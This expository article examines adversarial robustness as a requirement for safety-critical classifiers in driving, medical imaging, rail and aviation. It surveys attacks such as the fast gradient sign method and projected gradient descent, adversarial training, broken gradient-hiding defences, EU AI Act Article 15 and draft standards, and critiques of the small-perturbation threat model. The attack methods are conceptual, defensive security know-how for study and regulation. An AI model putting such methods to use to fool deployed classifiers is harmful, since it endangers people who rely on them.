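# Adversarial robustness as a requirement for safety-critical machine learning

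## How a small change to an input can change a classifier's answer

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its output stays the same under every small change to its input that an attacker could choose. Most trained models are not robust in this sense. An image classifier that labels nearly all ordinary photographs correctly will usually mislabel a photograph if someone alters its pixels to fool that particular model, even when the alteration is too small to see. Perception systems in autonomous vehicles and software that helps radiologists read scans now use such classifiers. A wrong label in these settings can hurt someone, so many researchers treat robustness as a requirement, though others think the requirement guards against the wrong thing. Researchers have also long disagreed about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. Training methods that make a network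 robust have tended to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argued that this loss comes from the methods rather than the task.

### Scores and a choice

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour images, has ten labels, including cat, truck and frog. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network for this task turns those numbers into ten scores. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the correct label gets the highest score on as many training images as possible.

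A classifier's scores change gradually as the input changes, but its label changes abruptly. Somewhere between a cat image and a truck image, the two highest scores tie and the label switches. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where such ties occur. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, so some images must lie close to it. Surprisingly, in almost every network tested, the boundary was very close to ordinary images.

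### The discovery

Research on these small input changes began with a security question. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) asked how easily an attacker could get a malicious PDF file past a trained detector. Their detectors counted the keywords in a file's internal structure. An attacker cannot easily remove the objects behind those keywords without corrupting the file, but can easily add more. With five to ten well-chosen additions, almost every malicious file got past a linear detector. Attackers without a copy of the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files, labelled with the real detector's verdicts, and attacking the substitute.

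Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in image networks and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a label they had chosen. Using this method, they altered several different pictures so that one well-known network labelled them all "ostrich", though each was hard to tell by eye from its original.

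Szegedy and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One network had a test error of 1.64%, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale, made it misclassify every image in the training set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. The adversarial changes also affected networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data and scaled up the changes made for one of them to size 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of that size. The flaw is therefore not specific to one training run, and an attacker may not need access to the model under attack.

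### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they behave too much like linear functions, which are themselves vulnerable when they have enough inputs. Early guesses had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Suppose a linear classifier decides between "cat" and "dog" by multiplying each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The total is cat's lead over dog. Suppose also that each value can change by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image.

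An attacker who wants to lower the score will reduce every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 contributions then push the same way, and the score moves by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms, so the score moves by about

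√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

Both changes alter each pixel value by the same amount. If the classifier's score for "cat" is 0.5 higher than its score for "dog", the first change switches its answer from cat to dog, while the second has almost no effect.

With n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on each change, the attacker can move the score by ε·m·n. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. This growth would be slower if the weights shrank as the input got bigger. But when all the weights are the same size, whatever that size is, the chosen change moves the score √n times as far as a typical random change. That ratio is about 55 here and about 388 for the 150,528 numbers in a common larger image format.

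This is why random testing does not find the worst case. If a tester tried a million random sign patterns on the cat image, the largest change in the score would typically be about 0.08. The chance that any given pattern reaches 0.5 is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰. The classifier's answer would stay the same in all million tests, even though anyone who knew the weights could defeat it at once. Training on random noise also gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random changes of ±ε at every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

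Real networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues tested how well a linear approximation describes them by building an attack based on it, the fast gradient sign method. The attack uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise with each input value. The attack moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, as if the network were linear around that image. This single step produced the 89.4% error rate just mentioned.

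The success of such a crude shortcut is decent evidence for near-linearity, but it has not settled the matter. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that no explanation is widely accepted. They propose that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can nudge many of them to shift one. This is similar to the arithmetic above, but it takes place inside the network. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that a network confidently assigns an enormous range of images to each class, most of which look like noise to a person. These images take up so much of the input space that every image lies near some wrong class. The role of input size has held up better than any particular mechanism. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino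 and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained networks on the same pictures at four resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose. They leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Saying exactly what the attacker may do

A model can only be called robust relative to a threat model, which states what an attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. To fit their application, Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add keywords to a PDF file but not remove any. Researchers usually divide attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network and all its weights, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not.

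Most research on image classifiers limits the distance between the original image and the attacker's version. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures, so it is the larger change under ℓ∞ but the smaller one under ℓ2. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest distance that the model has to withstand. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is a rough proxy for "looks the same to a person".

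A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. One standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

Robust accuracy measures both whether a classifier's answers are stable and whether they are correct. Yang and colleagues call a classifier robust at an input if its answer is the same everywhere within the radius, and astute there if that answer is also correct. A program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust, but its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), notes that when a prediction is confidently wrong, a stability guarantee only ensures that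 it stays confidently wrong for nearby inputs.

The definition also assumes that no allowed change turns the object into something else, because it counts the original label as correct throughout the allowed region. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they expected a constant answer "for problems with well-separated classes". Yang and colleagues made that condition precise by calling data r-separated when any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. Much of the dispute over accuracy is about whether real data meet this condition.

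The Lipschitz constant of a function bounds how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is L, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. For the linear cat-or-dog score under ℓ∞ distance, the constant is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72, so a change of 8/255 moves the score by at most 30.72 × 8/255, the same 0.96 as before. If cat leads by more than 0.96, no allowed change can flip the answer. The same reasoning underlies certificates, which are proven radii within which a model's answer cannot change.

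A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a classifier's scores can change as its input changes, is harder to apply to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant of each of the eight layers of an image network separately. No layer's bound was above 11, but together they multiply to an upper bound of roughly 790,000 for the whole network. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. Much of the later work therefore uses a local version, which limits how fast the scores change only near given points.

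### Searching for the worst case, and training on it

In a deep network, the gradient changes from place to place, so a single step in a fixed direction can fail to change the classifier's answer. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, takes tens or hundreds of small steps and recomputes the gradient of the loss at each one. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance, ε, of the original image. Each step moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then sets any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. An earlier version by Biggio and colleagues also included the projection step.

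Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a method of defence. They wrote the goal as one problem with two layers:

minimise over weights θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

x is an image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst allowed change to the image for the current weights, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights for which even the worst change does little harm. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs the attack against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Rerunning the attack for each batch adapts the perturbations to the network as its weights change.

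The inner problem has many local peaks, so the attack could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step attacks at a radius of 8/255, that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same in all three tests, and its accuracy fell because the attacks searched more thoroughly. Networks trained only on the one-step attack at that radius learned to handle the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness against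 projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack.

### What a failed attack is worth

Robust accuracy is defined over every allowed perturbation, but there are too many to test. At 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images around a single original. Experimenters therefore run the best attacks available and count the images the classifier still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Adversarial training has the same limitation, because it trains on the worst perturbation the attack found, which may not be the worst one allowed.

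Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack. Seven of them relied mainly on hiding the gradient, typically by cleaning up the image before classification with a step that has no usable derivative. This makes gradient-based attacks stall, so measured robustness looks high even though the adversarial examples still exist. Because the cleaned image is nearly identical to the original, an attacker can get around the defence by computing gradients as though the cleaning step did nothing. With this and similar techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat models set in the defences' own papers, and reduced four to 0% accuracy. They pointed out that a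 defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs to find only one that does.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020, and found that all of them could be broken. Adversarial training is the main exception. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the accuracy that Mądry's group had claimed for it, and it still holds up empirically, though only against the kind of perturbation used in training. Years of failed attempts by capable people are evidence that a network is hard to attack, but that evidence covers only the attacks tried so far, as it did for the tester with a million random sign patterns.

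## The case for requiring robustness in safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Advocates of requiring adversarial robustness in such systems usually start from four claims: a single error can do grave harm, an attacker can search for inputs that cause errors, every copy of a model fails on the same inputs, and people may not notice the change to an input. Only the second claim strictly requires an attacker. The others also apply, less strongly, to unintended faults. This distinction matters in practice because European law now has separate rules for accidents and attacks.

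### One error can be grave

Accuracy is an average that counts every mistake equally, so a classifier loses as much accuracy by confusing two harmless objects as by overlooking a person on the track. Safety engineers instead ask how often a particular function may fail dangerously. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom (2026), compares the two approaches for railways.

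Railway standards assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, each with a tolerable hazard rate. At level 4, the strictest, the rate is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The lower figure is equivalent to one failure in about 114,000 years. On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control is at level 4 and door control is at level 3, where the tolerable rate is ten times higher. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that the typical target for AI models is 80–99% accuracy.

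These figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy measures errors per input and the hazard rate measures failures per hour. For a rough conversion, suppose a camera on a train classifies ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. At 99% accuracy, it gets 360 wrong every hour. Most of those errors would do no harm, since software can wait for the same result in several frames before it acts. But if every error caused a hazard and the errors were independent, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would need an error rate below 3 × 10⁻¹³ per frame. With a 99% accurate classifier, the rest of the system would have to reduce the rate of hazardous errors by a factor of about 36 billion.

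Ordinary testing can hardly show that a safety-critical function fails less than once in 10⁸ hours. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years, without a single failure. A fleet of 10,000 trains running day and night would take more than three years to log that many hours, and a change to the software would restart the count.

This argument applies even without an attacker. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) likewise consider good results under ordinary test conditions insufficient in health care, transport, criminal justice and finance. But on its own, this premise only supports requiring that a system have very few dangerous failures. A model could meet that requirement and still have an adversarial example next to every image, as long as none of them turned up in use.

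### An attacker can choose the input

A model's error rate is the chance that it gets an input wrong when that input is drawn at random from the kind of data in the test set. An attacker instead chooses inputs to make the model fail, so the error rate puts no limit on how often attacks will succeed.

Let E be the set of inputs the model misclassifies. The ordinary error rate is the probability that an input x lies in E. The attacker's success rate is the probability that some point within distance ε of x lies in E. The attacker's success rate can be 100% even when the error rate is tiny, just as the lines of a fine grid cover very little of a page but pass close to every point on it. The CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined could therefore classify nearly all ordinary images correctly and still have zero robust accuracy. For the same reason, the requirement covers every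 change within the radius, not just typical ones.

The case for requiring adversarial robustness depends on the threat model. An attacker must want the system to err, be able to alter its input, and know enough about the model to search for an alteration that causes the error. Changing individual pixels in a train's camera feed, for example, would require access to the train's computers, and an attacker with that access may have simpler ways to do harm.

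Another argument for requiring robustness assumes no attacker and treats the worst case as a safety margin. If no change up to ε alters a classifier's answer, then no natural change of that size will either, such as sensor noise or image compression, and engineers do not have to list the natural changes in advance. That logic is sound, but the margin is small, because fog or a low sun can alter pixels by far more than 8/255. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give this difference little attention. They ask for performance that holds up in harsh light and weather, but propose to assess it partly by the size of the smallest change that fools the model.

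### Every copy has the same flaw

When one human driver misreads a sign, other drivers usually do not. But a carmaker installs the same network weights in every car of a given model, so an image that fools one car will fool the rest, and an attacker has to do the hard work of finding that image only once. Errors that nobody intends also repeat. If a certain mix of road markings and evening light confuses the network, it will confuse each car that comes past.

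Shared flaws also weaken redundancy, which is how engineers usually compensate for unreliable parts. If two independent detectors each miss one obstacle in 10,000, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. But two copies of one network given the same image will miss the same obstacles, so the second adds no protection.

Training a different network as the backup gives limited protection. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate data and found that one was about sixteen times as likely to fail under changes made for the other as under random noise of the same size. Those were small networks from 2013, so the exact ratio means little for a modern car, but the increase is still a reason not to rely on a second network. A radar does not process pixels, so it cannot share this flaw. Shared failures are therefore as much a reason to mix kinds of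 sensor as to make any one network robust.

### People may not notice

Designers often count on a person to catch a system's mistakes. This can work even when an adversarial change is too small to see. A radiologist who reads an altered scan herself will probably read it correctly, because the change doesn't affect what she sees. The check fails if she only looks for signs of tampering, finds none and accepts the computer's answer. In many systems nobody checks the output, either because there is no time, as in emergency braking, or because the system was meant to save someone the work.

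Lefebvre Renard and colleagues turn the premise into an acceptance criterion. They propose that engineers search for adversarial examples and check that each requires a change large enough either for a person to see or to make the error understandable. A model can meet this criterion and still have adversarial examples, as long as its mistakes make sense to people. The criterion is useful even if no attacker ever appears, because investigators and regulators will find it hard to accept a failure that nobody can explain.

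### The decisions at risk

The most detailed description of an attacker comes from medical imaging. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that health care is unusually exposed because so much money depends on what an image shows. In their illustration, a classifier confidently labels a picture of a mole benign, then labels it malignant with equal confidence after someone adds imperceptible noise. Such an error could lead an insurer to pay for a procedure. American doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes with payment in mind, and altering an image to justify a procedure would extend that practice. The person who wants the error also submits the image, so they don't need to break into any system.

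The article was a forecast, written when few insurers left such decisions to image classifiers. One remedy it discussed, storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture to reveal any later change, would expose the fraud without making the classifiers more robust.

In a hospital, a model's error could affect whether a patient has a biopsy or goes home. An attacker has less to gain there, and accidental changes to the input are a more obvious worry. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, whose images may differ in format or presentation from those a model was trained on.

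A driving system decides whether to brake or steer, and the usual example of a failure is a stop sign that the car misclassifies as another sign. Few people can alter the pixels inside someone else's car, so a realistic attacker would have to change the scene, for instance by putting stickers on the sign. The premise about shared flaws applies most strongly to driving, because one network may run in a very large fleet. People are also least able to catch errors here, because a passenger may have only a second or so to react.

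In aviation, how exposed a system is to adversarial changes depends heavily on the kind of input it takes. A vision system that guides a landing must locate the runway from camera images, which give an attacker as many numbers to change as any other photograph. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, decides whether to tell an aircraft to turn. Researchers have trained small neural networks to do the job of its large lookup tables, and each network takes only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. In a linear model, the √n advantage of a chosen change over a random one is only 2.2 for five inputs, compared with 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. It is also much easier to prove properties of networks this small.

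A railway camera system would have to decide whether an obstacle is on the rails or whether a lineside signal means stop. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways do not currently use AI for such decisions, because lives depend on them and existing standards give no clear way to show that a model complies. Their case is mostly about accidents and approval. The one attack on a signal image they show comes from a general survey of adversarial robustness, not from a trial on trains.

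To get past the obstacle, they propose that the system compute a certificate for each prediction as it runs. If the proven radius is too small, the system would hand the decision to a fallback, a slower and more exact check, or a person. They would also have engineers write down the conditions in which the model may operate, known as its operational design domain. In their example, the designers of a model that inspects welds specified an acceptable range of brightness, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 5 millimetres. These limits describe changes that cameras actually encounter, and such changes are very large when measured pixel by pixel.

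### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires systems that it classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider in breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

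Paragraph 4 of the article covers accidental failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those caused by their surroundings or by interaction with people. Redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, is one permitted way to achieve this.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" listed attacks, including adversarial examples.

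This is much looser than the requirement robustness researchers have in mind. The article gives no perturbation radius, and a provider could use the phrase "where appropriate" to argue that adversarial examples pose no real risk to its system. The listed measures also include detecting and responding to attacks, neither of which requires a robust model. An insurer that checked the fingerprint of every scan could reasonably claim to have complied. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a doctor who is allowed to submit a scan but not to alter it.

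Nolte and colleagues match paragraph 4 to what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which means coping with noise and with data that differ from the training data, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. The Act therefore places adversarial robustness under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for the non-adversarial kind. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines had counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity when it drafted the Act. Nolte and colleagues think the split will cause trouble because the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate threats.

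They also find that the two paragraphs require different amounts of effort. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attackers. They explain the difference by arguing that a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over what strangers do. That may be reasonable as a rule about blame, but it reverses the security argument, which holds that the requirement should be strictest because of attackers.

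Neither duty is absolute. Other articles of the Act require providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. They also allow some risk to remain and call for an "appropriate balance" between requirements. The old disagreement about whether robustness must reduce accuracy therefore matters legally. If it must, a provider has to decide how much of each is appropriate, and can defend a fragile model as the more accurate choice. If Yang and colleagues are right that the loss of accuracy comes from today's training methods, that defence should cease to hold as the methods improve. Nolte and colleagues mention the dispute without taking a side, but they want standards to settle which accuracy measure providers should use when assessing robustness.

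Nolte and colleagues describe a common measure of robustness, the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on altered data, where a smaller difference is better. A program that answers "cat" to everything would get a perfect score, because altering the data doesn't change its accuracy. A regulator would therefore need to see the accuracy on altered data, not just the difference.

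### When the article applies, and to what

The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by certain EU product-safety laws.

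Medical devices belong to that later group, but cars, aircraft and trains do not. An annex to the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A includes the law on medical devices, and Article 15 applies directly to AI in those products. Section B contains the laws on vehicle approval, civil aviation and the rail system. Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by Section B from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend the transport laws to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

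A classifier that reads scans will have to satisfy Article 15 in 2028, but a pedestrian detector in a car will be subject to the vehicle rules in force then, which may differ from Article 15. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are right that many railway uses of AI count as high-risk, but railway law sets the requirements for the safety components of trains, even when they are high-risk.

### A radius, a test or a threshold

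A rule could fix a perturbation radius, prescribe a test, or set a threshold such as a minimum robust accuracy, so that engineers can check whether a system's robustness is "appropriate". In the EU, these details belong mainly in harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

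Work on the robustness standard for the EU AI Act has barely begun. In December 2025, the *Robustness guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, still expected the draft standard prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", to be the foundation for assessing both. By July 2026, an official list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), gave prEN 18229-2 the title "Transparency". That draft no longer covers robustness, so it sets no radius, test or threshold for it. Accuracy now has its own draft, Part 4 of the series, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes. Robustness has become Part 5, and the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted special measures to have the Act's key standards available by the end of 2026.

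Adversarial examples are covered by a separate draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, which supports paragraph 5 of Article 15 and went out for comment in May 2026. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", but does not quantify "small". Its chapter on verification does provide for testing, with clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. If EU law ever acquires a pass mark for adversarial attacks, it will probably come through those criteria. The introduction disclaims any guarantee against all attacks, and it lets a provider substitute other measures for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider can justify the choice.

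International standards mostly describe methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust, according to the scope given in CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. An engineer who follows it still has to decide what to prove, and for what radius. A draft third part, on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2026), includes material on measuring adversarial robustness and on "separability metrics", so engineers may soon begin to consider how far apart the classes lie.

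Guidance for individual sectors also leaves the perturbation radius and the pass mark to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, sets out a process in which engineers derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, choose tests to match, and argue from the results that the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions, but it covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them, not more autonomous ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in medical devices lists model evasion, its term for inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification, among the threats that manufacturers should consider.

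The Spanish guideline is one of the few documents to specify a numerical test. AESIA's example is a system that flags false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words in each at random, and measures how much the system's answers vary. This is a sensible check on ordinary variation, but it would be no use against an attacker, because random changes can miss the ones an attacker would choose, just as a million random sign patterns failed to change the cat-or-dog classifier's answer. The guideline is not binding, and it assigns protection against adversarial attacks to cybersecurity, so the test is not a mistake within the guideline's own scope. But a provider who ran this test and reported a "robust" system could seriously mislead a buyer who understood the word as researchers do.

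### The advice against a single test

Some researchers think sector-specific standards should supply the missing numbers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the planned EU standards are too general and proposes a layered system. General standards would define shared terms and principles, standards for each domain would identify its particular risks, and a repository that providers could add to would keep the recommended methods up to date.

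Owotogbe and colleagues reached a similar view after asking what a robustness audit should involve. They drew 43 audit requirements from a review of 74 studies, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. They advise standards bodies to set common requirements for supporting a robustness claim "rather than mandate a single test, metric, or threshold". An audit would begin with a specific claim that defines the system, the behaviour that must hold, the changes under which it must hold and the standard it must meet. The auditor would then judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and would reassess it when the system or its surroundings change significantly.

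The survey supports this advice only indirectly. About 83% of practitioners agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, but none of the 43 requirements covered whether regulators should fix a threshold. The sample was also small and self-selected, with 143 replies to 1,720 invitations, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

The history of broken defences is a better argument for the advice. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined looked strong because they hid the gradient from the standard attacks. A regulation that named one attack would reward developers for hiding the gradient from it. A threshold without a named attack would be no better, because robust accuracy depends on how strong an attack the tester uses. With a legal minimum of 50%, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained would have passed against a one-step attack and failed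 against a twenty-step attack.

The flexible approach also has a weakness, because providers who write their own claims can choose ones that are easy to meet. Owotogbe and colleagues would counter this by requiring providers to justify their methods and thresholds, and auditors to disclose whatever they could not examine. How well that works will depend on how much the auditors know about attacks, since a radius of 1/255 and a one-step test can seem adequate to someone who doesn't know how weak they are.

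## The case that small perturbations are the wrong thing to guard against

Some researchers object to the threat model itself. They think a regulator could choose a large perturbation radius, require the strongest known attack and still measure the wrong thing. An attacker can make changes that anyone would notice, and rarely needs gradients to find them. Fog, glare and unfamiliar scenes probably cause far more errors than attackers do. A car also has more than one sensor and classifies a sign many times as it approaches, so a single wrong label may never affect its braking.

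### The rules of the game

The fullest statement of the critique is *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, whose earlier work had helped to start the field. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed the same game, in which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, can change it by no more than ε, and wins if the model gets it wrong.

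Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real attackers who would have to obey those rules. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get it past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with a cropped picture. Someone banned from a building has to look like an ordinary visitor to the guards, who have no original face to compare the disguise with. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement, and a thief can hold anything up to the camera of a stolen phone. None of these people needs an invisible change, and the researchers "were unable to find a compelling example" of anyone who does.

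The billing fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described a year later comes close, since a human auditor might look at the scan. But a dishonest doctor could also submit another patient's scan, which would fool both the auditor and the model.

Even when an attacker must go unnoticed, pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but it changes some pixel values from 0 to 1 where black meets white, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255.

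Papers on defences often use a stop sign to show why small changes matter. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Wind knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a missing sign endangers every driver and somebody will soon report it, whereas a sticker that passes for graffiti could stay up for months and affect only automated cars.

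They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the input wrong. This attack succeeds more often against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist perturbations, which misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, than against the undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues examined, which misclassifies 5.2%.

Goodfellow dissented from this part of the paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find them, how reliably they recur and whether other models share them. The fast gradient sign method finds one point near each image that fools most undefended models, even though such points are a tiny share of all possible inputs. This seems the better account of the risk to a car. An attacker with a reliable method can create a misread sign at the most dangerous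 junction in town, instead of depending on naturally misread signs wherever they happen to stand.

### What attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of how people attack machine-learning systems in practice. A security company gave them data from a phishing detector it ran for customers. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 web pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

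This sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would misclassify a well-made adversarial example with high confidence, so the page would be missing from the sample and the experts who review doubtful cases would never see it.

A 2021 contest gives better evidence. Teams competed to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing.

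Researchers who break defences have reached similar views. Carlini (2021), who helped expose the hidden-gradient defences, listed malware among the problems where "Lp perturbations don't matter", meaning that limits on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance are irrelevant to the attacker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries.

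All of this comes from computer security, where attackers have collected tricks for decades. They have no comparable collection for cars, but the bag over the stop sign suggests that the first tricks will be crude.

### Failures without an attacker

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Critics think engineers should work on conditions like these rather than on small perturbations.

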